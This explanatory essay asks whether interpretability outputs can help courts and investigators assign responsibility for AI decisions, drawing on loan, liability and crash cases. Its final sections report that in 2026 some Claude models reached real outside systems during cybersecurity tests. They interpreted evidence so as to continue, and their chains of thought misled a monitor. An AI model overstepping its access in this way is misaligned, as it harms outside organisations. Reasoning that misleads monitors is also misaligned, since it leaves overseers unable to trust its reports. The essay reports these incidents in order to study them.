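# Can interpretability explain AI decisions well enough to assign responsibility?

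## Responsibility, explanation and interpretability: the basic ideas

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Courts, regulators and accident investigators also want explanations when an AI system refuses someone a loan or helps to cause a crash, because they have to decide who pays for the harm and who must change their practice. Whether the explanations researchers can produce are good enough for those decisions depends a good deal on what "responsible" and "explain" mean, and people who argue about AI often use both words in several senses at once.

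### One refused loan

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. When he asked why, the company first replied that its decision needed no justification, then that it had relied on a score from an outside service, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. The man had no record of missed payments, so the service had scored him on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, and nobody had looked at his income. The service gave men fewer points than women because men default more often, and it gave Finnish speakers fewer points than Swedish speakers.

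An applicant in that position wants to know what counted against him and whether he can do anything about it. If the explanation is his group's default rate, he learns what counted against him but almost nothing about what he can do.

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal heard the case after an ombudsman had investigated for more than a year. It had to answer the narrower question of whether the refusal was based on characteristics that a lender may not use in that way. It found that the man would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. In March 2018 it prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the order.

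Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman took up a complaint against the same company and examined the system as a whole. The European Data Protection Board published the outcome as *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). The ombudsman objected to a blanket upper age limit because age alone does not show whether someone can or will pay. The ombudsman also ordered the company to tell the complainant the logic behind the automated decision, and to change its notices so that any applicant could understand the grounds for a decision.

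The tribunal and the data protection authority needed different explanations of the score. The tribunal needed a comparison between this man and someone who differed from him in one respect, while the authority needed the rules that the system applied to everyone. The scoring system was fairly simple, little more than a table of points, and anyone with the table could have worked out the answer by hand. Many newer systems contain no such table, and interpretability research tries to explain how they reach their decisions.

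### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish the senses of "responsibility", and Karin Boxer reprints it in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man is responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. He gets drunk every night and the ship goes down, so he is responsible for the loss in the sense that he caused it. He blames the winter storms instead. A storm can also be responsible in this causal sense, which doesn't require a mind. A court then finds him legally responsible for the deaths. This is liability, which means the law may punish him or make him pay.

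Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, objects that accounts like Hart's focus too much on blame and neglect something more basic, a person's ability to answer for what he or she did. Philosophers now usually call this answerability. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, gives the example of a neighbour who tells you that he drove into your parked car and badly damaged it. You would expect him to explain himself before you decided whether to blame him. Perhaps he swerved to avoid a child, which would justify what he did. Perhaps his steering failed although he had maintained the car properly, which would excuse him. Either way, he accepts that he owes you an answer. He becomes liable to blame only if his answer is inadequate, for example if he swerved to avoid a snail.

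The loan case involves all of these senses. The outside service's score was a cause of the refusal. Svea Ekonomi, as a lender, had a legal duty not to discriminate, and the tribunal's order exposed it to a fine. When the man asked why he had been refused, the company declined to answer for its decision, saying that no justification was necessary.

Failing to explain an automated decision can itself be an offence. In *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), Hamburg's data protection commissioner reported a fine of €492,000 against a finance company whose automated system had refused credit cards to several people with good credit. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not give them the legally required information. Some philosophers would go further than the law. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research leader whose AI secretary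 turns down so many meetings that a student loses access to supervision. They argue that the research leader owes the student an answer even if nobody can reconstruct which factors the software used.

Policy writing tends to prefer the word "accountability". *Follow the Norm* (2026) defines it as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment, so accountability in this sense is answerability to an institution.

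The senses of responsibility depend on one another, but less closely than people assume. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) treats causal responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for liability. Even so, people often infer liability from causal responsibility. The paper mentions an NHS England document that advises people investigating patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because readers take it to imply blame.

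### Why the law looks past the model

Porter and colleagues point out that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. Software can have tasks, but it cannot have legal duties and no court can hold it liable. A court therefore looks to the provider that developed the system, the deployer that used it, and perhaps an individual operator. It does so even in cases where some philosophers argue that nobody had enough control or foresight to deserve blame.

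Liability does not necessarily fall on whichever of these people contributed most to the harm. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but investigators also documented serious engineering failures. Porter and colleagues note that only the driver carried criminal liability.

An explanation of a model has legal value only as far as it helps someone judge a person's conduct or a product. Suppose an investigator finds that the obstacle detector on a crewless ship missed a fishing boat because of sun glare on the water. That finding helps to decide liability only when someone also asks whether the manufacturer tested the detector in glare, or whether the operator knew about the weakness and sent the ship out anyway.

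Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for an injury it caused, whether or not it did anything wrong. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that the defendant's explanation of its decision is then irrelevant. In the United States, for example, someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages regardless of how the manufacturer chose the design.

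### What a trained model is

A model is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers, *x*, describing a case and returns a number, *f*(*x*). For a credit model, the list might hold an applicant's income, debts and missed payments, and the result might be an estimated chance of default. A separate rule, such as "refuse above 10%", turns the estimate into a decision.

The function contains adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with roughly arbitrary weights and run the model on past loans whose outcomes they know. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The developers repeat this many times and keep the final weights. No one ever writes down a rule for telling good borrowers from bad ones.

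In a small model the weights are still readable. If the score is

*w*₁ × income + *w*₂ × debts + *w*₃ × missed payments,

then a large negative *w*₃ means that missed payments pull the score down, for every applicant and by the same amount each time. A neural network is different. Each of its units, or neurons, adds up weighted inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer, and a large network has billions of weights. What any one of them does to the output depends on the others and on the case at hand. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that neurons and weights often fail to line up with any meaningful role. Many researchers now think that a network spreads a single concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. Someone who opens the file and finds the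 value 0.0173 has found nothing that reads as a reason.

The inputs can be just as hard to understand. A car's sensors deliver pixels, and a hospital system may take in tens of thousands of variables about a patient whom a doctor would describe as having sepsis. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that a model can reconstruct a person's age or sex from their shopping data. This matters in discrimination cases, because a lender that deletes the column marked "sex" has not shown that sex played no part in its decisions.

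### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases. The difference matters because a model can refuse one applicant over payment history and the next over income, and an accurate summary of its general behavior may be wrong about either refusal. The man who wanted building materials needed a local explanation. The data protection authority's demand for the logic of the system was closer to a request for a global one.

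Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are interpretable as they stand, which means a person can predict or audit what they will do from their structure alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists linear models, decision lists and rule sets as examples. For models that were not built to be understandable, researchers compute a post hoc explanation by applying a second procedure after training.

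Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend treating that second procedure as a separate system. It takes the same input *x* as the model and produces a human-readable rule, which also makes a prediction. The explanation is locally faithful if the rule and the model agree on *x* and still agree when *x* is changed slightly. More generally, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. The question of faithfulness hardly arises with an interpretable model, since the model is its own explanation.

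A decision can be explained without publishing the code. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, for example, an examiner can resubmit the application with only the race changed and see whether the answer changes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues hold that most legal demands for explanation are requests to know which factors mattered, whether changing one would have changed the result, or why two similar cases came out differently.

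An interpretability output is anything that an interpretability method produces about a model. Four kinds come up often.

A saliency map is a picture or marked-up text that shows which parts of an input most affected the output. For a chest X-ray that a model has labelled as pneumonia, it is typically a heat map laid over the scan.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. An applicant refused a loan might learn that missed payments lowered their score by 30 points and income raised it by 12.

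A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the Finnish tribunal found that the company would have lent the money if the applicant had been a woman.

A circuit is a set of components and their connections inside a neural network that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour. They look for circuits by intervening on components, for instance by switching one off or replacing its activity with activity recorded on another input, and seeing how this affects the output.

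### Causes and justifications

A complete account of what caused someone's behaviour can still fail to justify it. Gardner compares two stories in which A hits B. In the first, the blow makes B fall and knock C over. In the second, it provokes B, who mistakes C for A and knocks him down. B has reasons to give only in the second story, since in the first he fell as any heavy object would have. People can also explain their own behaviour by causes alone, such as a gust of wind or a movement disorder. Gardner thinks they then explain themselves away as rational beings, because explaining oneself as a rational being means offering a justification or an excuse.

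Saliency maps, attributions, counterfactuals and circuits describe, or aim to describe, what produced an output. A justification has to show that the decision was right or permitted, which requires a standard from outside the model. If a lender defends refusing credit by pointing to missed payments, an attribution can support the factual claim that missed payments lowered the score. Whether missed payments are a fair ground for refusal is a question for credit law and the lender.

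Explaining how a decision was made is different from justifying it, but the two are easily confused. Doshi-Velez and colleagues remark that people who ask about a decision generally want the reasons or justifications for it, then define an explanation as a description of the process that led from the inputs to the conclusion. The definition is workable, but such a description can be completely accurate and still leave open whether anyone should have used the process. Baum and colleagues think a suitably built system could respond to reasons so dependably that those reasons would faithfully explain its outputs. Even on their view, the justification has to come from the person who set the system to work.

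In the Svea Ekonomi case, the causes of the decision do not seem to have been in much doubt once the ombudsman had investigated, and the dispute was over whether the decision was justified. The lender cited economic reasons, according to the Finnish Non-Discrimination Ombudsman's account on the website of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The tribunal held that nobody can infer a person's ability to repay from where they live, even with statistical methods. After the ruling, the lender's country manager insisted that no outside body should be able to define its credit criteria. The company announced an appeal but never made one.

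## What a court must establish before it holds someone liable

To win a lawsuit over an AI system, a claimant must prove more than that the system behaved badly. Each type of claim has elements, which are the facts the claimant has to prove, and a claimant who fails on one usually loses. In an ordinary civil case in England or the United States, the claimant must show that each element is more likely true than not. What an explanation of a model can contribute therefore depends largely on the type of claim.

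### Negligence

Negligence is the general claim for harm caused by carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm is of a kind that courts compensate.

A tribunal in British Columbia went through all four in a 2024 claim against Air Canada. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it replied that he could apply for the reduction after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this. Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability* that the airline disowned the answer by calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument. It found a duty because Moffatt was a customer, and a breach because the airline had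 not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. He had relied on the answer when he booked, and it cost him about C$650. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal decided the case without that information.

Breach is harder to prove when the harm comes from a failure that nobody noticed in testing. The claimant then needs evidence from before the accident, such as which conditions the developer tested, what error rates it found and what a further precaution would have cost. For the crewless ship that missed a fishing boat in sun glare, the test log would probably be the most useful document, but an interpretability output could add to it. Suppose developers routinely ran heat maps at the time, and one would have shown the detector responding to reflections on the water instead of to hulls. The claimant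 can argue that a reasonable developer would have run one and seen the problem. The argument is much weaker if the method appeared only after the accident, because a court judges care by what people could have known at the time.

### Causation

Courts usually start with the but-for test, in which they ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's breach. If it would have, the breach did not cause it.

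The test is about the defendant's conduct, but most interpretability methods hold the model *f* fixed and study how its output depends on the input *x* or on the model's internal parts. Suppose the alleged breach was training a car's pedestrian detector on too few night-time images. The court then has to compare *f*(*x*) with *f*′(*x*), where *x* is the input from the night of the accident and *f*′ is the detector the developer would have produced with a proper set of images. If dark clothing lowered the detection score in *f*, it becomes plausible that *f*′ would have detected the pedestrian, but somebody may have to train *f*′ and run it to prove this. The comparison is easier if the breach came after training. For example, if an operator switched off an emergency brake, an expert can replay the recorded data with the brake on.

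The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. In the textbook example, two people separately light fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway, and under the but-for test neither caused the loss.

Scoring systems can produce the same result. Suppose a lender adds 6 penalty points each for missed payments, high debts and a short employment history, and refuses anyone with 12 or more. Three agencies each falsely report a different one of these problems about the same applicant, who therefore scores 18. Correcting any one report would only lower the score to 12, so the lender would still refuse. Under the but-for test, no agency caused the refusal, even though the applicant would have got the loan if all three reports had been accurate.

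Legal theorists devised the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test for cases like this. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré worked out the idea, and Richard Wright named it in 1985. A condition counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and that was enough for the result, but would not have been enough without it. The first two false reports together give 12 points, which is enough for a refusal under the lender's rule. Without the first report, that set has only 6 points, which is not enough. So the first report is a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the other two.

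Anyone can check a scorecard by going through the combinations of its factors. Three yes-or-no factors have 8 combinations, but thirty have over a billion, and a neural network may take thousands of inputs. A court rarely has to test every combination, though, because the parties usually argue about only a few acts.

The NESS test also counts far too many things as causes. The applicant's own decision to ask for a loan was a necessary element of the set. Courts therefore apply further limits, and in negligence the main one is foreseeability. A defendant is liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in its position could have foreseen, though the exact sequence of events need not be foreseeable. This matters for machine learning because developers often cannot predict a particular output. Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that responsibility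 should follow the human intentions behind a system, and notes that an engineer who trains a model does not know which words it will generate for a given user. The engineer may still know that the model sometimes invents accusations against real people. Complaints, earlier incidents and the developer's own test results can show that.

### Defective products

In product liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. Under EU law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. For design defects, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

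Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, set out what a court would need explained to decide liability. The three, a lawyer and two computer scientists, derived their requirements from legal doctrine and did not test them on judges. They think a claimant suing a producer needs an explanation that identifies something like a failed sensor, faulty hardware, or a design or training process unsuited to the conditions in which the system operated. The court may also want failure rates for the whole fleet, to see how often the system malfunctions and in what situations, and an explanation of a single decision cannot supply those. One car's failure to brake might be a freak event, or it might happen whenever that type of car drives into low sun, and a court would treat the two very differently.

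If the user may be at fault, the court needs to know when the user could rely on the system, what information the user had for judging its outputs, and whether the user could override it. If a doctor followed a wrong recommendation, the court must decide whether the error should have been evident to the doctor. For this purpose, Buiten and colleagues introduce second-order explanations, meaning evidence about the explanations that users received before and during operation. If the system showed the doctor a confident, plausible reason for prescribing the wrong drug, that would help the doctor's defence even if the reason had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. A clear warning that the doctor ignored would weaken it. Courts may also want to see what the producer told certifiers and regulators.

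Buiten and colleagues accept that a court will not always need a detailed account of what happened inside the system. But they want to stop producers from pleading "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know", and think a producer should have to explain what it did to reduce the system's unpredictability. They also suggest that the argument that a product was defective could be stronger if a reasonable, more explainable design was available.

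In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known American case of this kind, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters, killed himself. In May 2025, at the pleading stage, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, and she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that its output was speech, as Hilbert reports. A judge at this stage assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so nobody had to explain why the model produced any particular sentence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design caused the boy's death.

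### What a person or company knew

Fraud and most serious crimes require proof of a state of mind, as do punitive damages in many American states. Courts look for that state of mind in people. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whether one side in a series of cryptocurrency trades had known that the other was making a mistake. Software had made the trades without human involvement, at about 250 times the market price. The majority asked what the programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, and found that he had not known of any mistake. The programs were deterministic, so the same input always gave the same output. It is less clear whose knowledge would count if the software had learned its strategy from data.

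Hilbert mentions that the jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a case about the design of social media, found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". Interpretability research could contribute to a finding like that, depending on when it was done. If a company's researchers discover before release that a hiring model infers applicants' ages, their report is evidence that the company knew, but if an expert discovers this only three years later for the trial, it is evidence only about the model. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer that it not study its models, although failing to study them may itself breach the duty of care.

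### Discrimination

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination.

Disparate treatment can be simple to prove when someone has written a discriminatory rule into the software. Hilbert cites a recruitment system that automatically rejected women over 54 and men over 59. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over it in 2022. According to the commission, one rejected applicant got an interview after resubmitting the same application with a later date of birth. Comparing the two applications provided a but-for test without anyone having to inspect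 the software. The company settled the following year.

The case is harder when a model has learned to infer age or sex from other data. An expert might show that it does so, perhaps by finding the characteristic represented inside the network. But disparate treatment generally requires intent, so the claimant would still have to connect the model's inference to a decision by the employer or the developer.

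A claimant alleging disparate impact starts by comparing selection rates. If an employer's software passes 60 of 100 younger applicants and 30 of 100 older ones, the older group's rate is half the younger group's, well below the four-fifths that American regulators have used as a rule of thumb. The employer can reply that the practice is necessary for the job, and the claimant can answer that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. A feature attribution might help with that last step by showing which input produces the gap and could be dropped. But Buiten and colleagues warn against confusing a technical fault with a legal one, because even when a dataset is biased, a court still has to decide whether the outcome violated the right not to suffer discrimination.

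Sometimes the most revealing fact about a model is in its specification. Hilbert describes a widely used type of American healthcare algorithm that steered extra care away from Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it favoured. The designers had told it to predict past healthcare costs instead of health needs. Anyone who knew this could have suspected the problem without examining the model's weights.

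In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and been rejected every time. In July 2024 the judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his claim of disparate impact go forward, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She did not hold the company liable, though Hilbert writes that the court did. She had only the complaint to go on. In it, Mobley alleged that the rejections came from many different employers that all used Workday's software, and that one arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, when a person is unlikely to have read the application. These details are reasonable evidence that software made the decision, but they don't show how it scored him or whether it rejects older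 or Black applicants more often than others.

### The Munich ruling on Google's summaries

In June 2026 newspapers reported that the Munich Regional Court I (2026) had made Google liable for its AI search summaries in a judgment of 28 May. In January, Google's autocomplete had offered the German word for "scam" alongside the name of a publisher's online shop. Searching for the two together brought up an AI overview that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and dubious business practices. A second search a few days later produced an accusation about bills for phone calls that never took place. The overviews had mixed the publisher up with other companies.

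The publisher and a subsidiary applied for an injunction, which does not require fault under German law (LG München I, 2026). The judges treated the overviews as Google's own statements, reasoning that Google had introduced the AI and nobody else could influence its algorithms.

The evidence was ordinary. The publishers submitted copies of the overviews and a printout of a results page. The judges compared the text with the linked sources and found that none of them connected the publishers with the other companies. The article that Google cited first did not mention the publishers. A trade association stated in an affidavit that there was no connection. The publishers had also complained to Google on 2 February, and a similar overview was still appearing eight days later.

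German courts place the burden of proof on whoever makes a seriously damaging factual claim, so Google had to prove the overview's claims that the publishers ignored written inquiries and kept demanding money from customers who had already paid. It offered reviews by unknown customers, which the judges thought insufficient. The judges considered another claim, that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency, too mild to shift the burden, and the publishers lost on it because they had not shown it to be untrue. The same model produced all these statements, and nobody explained how. The rulings differed because Google had to prove the more damaging claims, while the publishers had to disprove the milder one.

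The injunction is interim, and Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that a Frankfurt court had already accepted in September 2025 that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because the overview in that case was not false.

Another chamber of the Munich court had gone further in November 2025 and made a finding about what a model contained. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) state that a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original work with the output of a simple prompt. If the output reproduces the lyrics nearly word for word, a judge can conclude that the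 model has stored them, even without knowing where in the model they are.

### A court that used feature importance

At least one court has relied on an interpretability output. The Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices, had misled consumers. For each hotel, the site displayed one offer more prominently than the rest. Australia's consumer regulator argued that people would assume this offer was the cheapest or otherwise the best, when Trivago chose it mainly by how much the booking site would pay per click. The judge therefore needed to know how much each factor affected Trivago's choice of offer.

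The regulator's expert, Victor Bajanov, trained a second model to predict from Trivago's data which offer would win, then calculated how much each factor contributed to the predictions. The payment per click contributed the most, at 52.9% to 59.2%, while the price of the room contributed 1% or less. Trivago's expert, David Parkes of Harvard, had the weights of the actual algorithm. He varied its inputs and measured the effect on which offer won. In his results, price contributed the most, at 45.5% to 60.0%, followed by the payment, at 33.8% to 44.8%.

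Neither expert had miscalculated. Parkes drew a comparison with flats in his own neighbourhood, where rents are all about the same because nobody visits an overpriced one. An analysis of those flats would suggest that tenants care about natural light and hardly at all about rent, when rent matters so much that every landlord has to match the others. In the same way, he argued, the serious contenders on Trivago had similar prices, and the payment decided between them. The experts eventually agreed that their methods suited different questions. Bajanov's accounted for the outcomes in the data, and Parkes's showed how the selection would respond to changed inputs.

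The judge found both useful and did not choose between them, since even on Parkes's figures the payment was a very significant factor. Both experts also accepted that the algorithm had put a more expensive offer ahead of a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings, and that when it passed over the cheapest offer, a difference in payment explained the choice more than anything else did. The judge did not accept Parkes's suggestion that a high payment indicated a better offer, because neither expert could see how booking sites set their bids. On appeal, the Federal Court of Australia agreed with him on this point. In a later judgment, the trial judge, Moshinsky, set the penalty at A$44.7 million.

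Trivago's algorithm was a scoring formula with about a dozen known inputs, much simpler than a neural network with billions of weights. The regulator's case also concerned the site's general practice, so the judge did not have to determine why a particular offer ranked first for a particular customer.

### When the claimant cannot prove the defect

Someone injured by an AI product may have no conclusive evidence of their own, and most of the evidence will be on the manufacturer's computers. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so handing over a file of model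 weights may not be enough. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

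A broader rule covers technically complex cases. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, and shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The directive's preamble gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. How much this helps claimants will vary by country. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so a rule that accepts likelihood considerably lowers the standard of proof. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so claimants there may gain little.

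The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. It is then the manufacturer who needs an explanation of the model, and it has the weights, logs and engineers to produce one.

People can use the directive to claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss. It would therefore not have helped the Finnish loan applicant or the Munich publishers. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes it as a way to reduce the difficulties that opaque algorithms create for legal liability. Under certain conditions, once a claimant had proved the defendant's fault, the court would have presumed that the fault led to the AI system's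 output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claimants who have to prove fault still depend on the rules of evidence in their own member state.

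## What incident investigators look for and what they have used

A court only has to decide the claim in front of it. Accident investigators try to work out what happened in enough detail to prevent the next accident, so they also look at causes that no claimant has raised and that nobody could sue over.

### Investigation without blame

Civil aviation set the pattern of separating accident investigation from blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, follows a similar rule. A federal statute also bars people who sue for damages from using the Board's report as evidence. They may use its investigators' factual reports, so a claimant can rely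 on the recorded speeds and times but has to prove the cause separately in court. The separation is meant to help investigators, since engineers and witnesses are likely to tell them more if their answers cannot decide a lawsuit.

Investigators usually start with a timeline and then ask what made each step possible. The psychologist James Reason, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), distinguished active failures, such as a pilot's mistake, from latent conditions, such as poor training or a badly designed control, which may have existed for years. A negligence claimant needs one breach that caused the harm, but an investigator can list a dozen contributing causes involving the operator, the company and the regulator without deciding how much each should pay.

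### The Tempe crash, second by second

The NTSB investigated a system built on machine learning after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, and published its findings as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The car's logs recorded how its software classified her and the path it predicted she would take.

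| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None calculated |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
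| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software began a one-second pause before braking, which Uber had introduced to stop the car from reacting to false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and started to slow down, and it hit her at 39 mph.

The sensors had therefore detected her in plenty of time. Two design choices explain why the car did not brake. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The investigators learned this from the logs and from Uber's account of its design. They did not have to explain why the classification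 kept changing, which an interpretability researcher would probably have asked first.

Video from inside the car showed that the safety driver looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show. The Board found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because the phone distracted her throughout the trip.

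It then listed contributing factors. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk and did too little to supervise its drivers or counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The company had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Supervisors seldom checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at drivers, and the company had no dedicated safety manager. The Board traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also named Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

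Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo, which made the car, simulated the approach with that braking switched on. In 17 of 20 variations the car avoided Herzberg, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation is close to the but-for comparison a court would want, and it tested the emergency braking without examining its internal workings.

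Most of the changes the Board called for concerned Uber and its regulators. But its statement of probable cause begins with the driver's phone, so it is easy to read as a verdict on her, whatever the rules say about blame.

### What records an AI agent should leave

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser. To reconstruct what it did, an investigator needs different records from the positions and speeds in a car's logs. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt methods from safety engineering to this problem. They sort the possible causes of an incident into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as malicious instructions planted on a web page, and cognitive factors such as misunderstanding a request.

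Suppose someone asks an agent for a flight to Birmingham, meaning the one in England, and it buys a ticket to Alabama. The developer may have trained the agent to avoid asking questions. A travel site may have contained hidden text steering visitors' agents towards a particular airline. Or the agent may have had the user's British address and overlooked it. Any of these could have caused the mistake, and in each case a different person could have prevented it.

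To tell them apart, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs would include the user's prompts and the agent's chain of thought, which is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. Public incident databases rarely contain this material because it can be private or commercially sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers and deployers keep it and give it to investigators on request.

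The chain of thought has no equivalent in the Tempe logs. It looks like a running, plain-English explanation of the agent's actions, and an investigator will be tempted to take it at face value. Investigators of several incidents in 2026 had to decide how far to trust it.

### Anthropic's first diagnosis

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude models had got into the real computer systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests a model has to find data hidden on a simulated network. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

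After OpenAI disclosed an incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three similar ones, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It judged them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. The models had wrongly but "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic followed the engineering practice of a blameless postmortem and approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

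The evidence for this diagnosis came mostly from the models' own chains of thought. Claude Mythos 5, for example, considered early on that it might be on the real internet, but then wrote that it was in a simulation and held to that view. The newest of the three models, an unreleased research model, stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic found this hopeful but warned against concluding much from three isolated incidents.

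By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described an operational security failure and two alignment problems: the models seemed to have interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. The configuration error was still the proximate cause, but it was no longer a sufficient explanation.

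### Searching the transcripts

The July search had missed some runs. Staff found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

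A search like this can fail if the transcript misleads the reviewing model. In a separate check, Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, also a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

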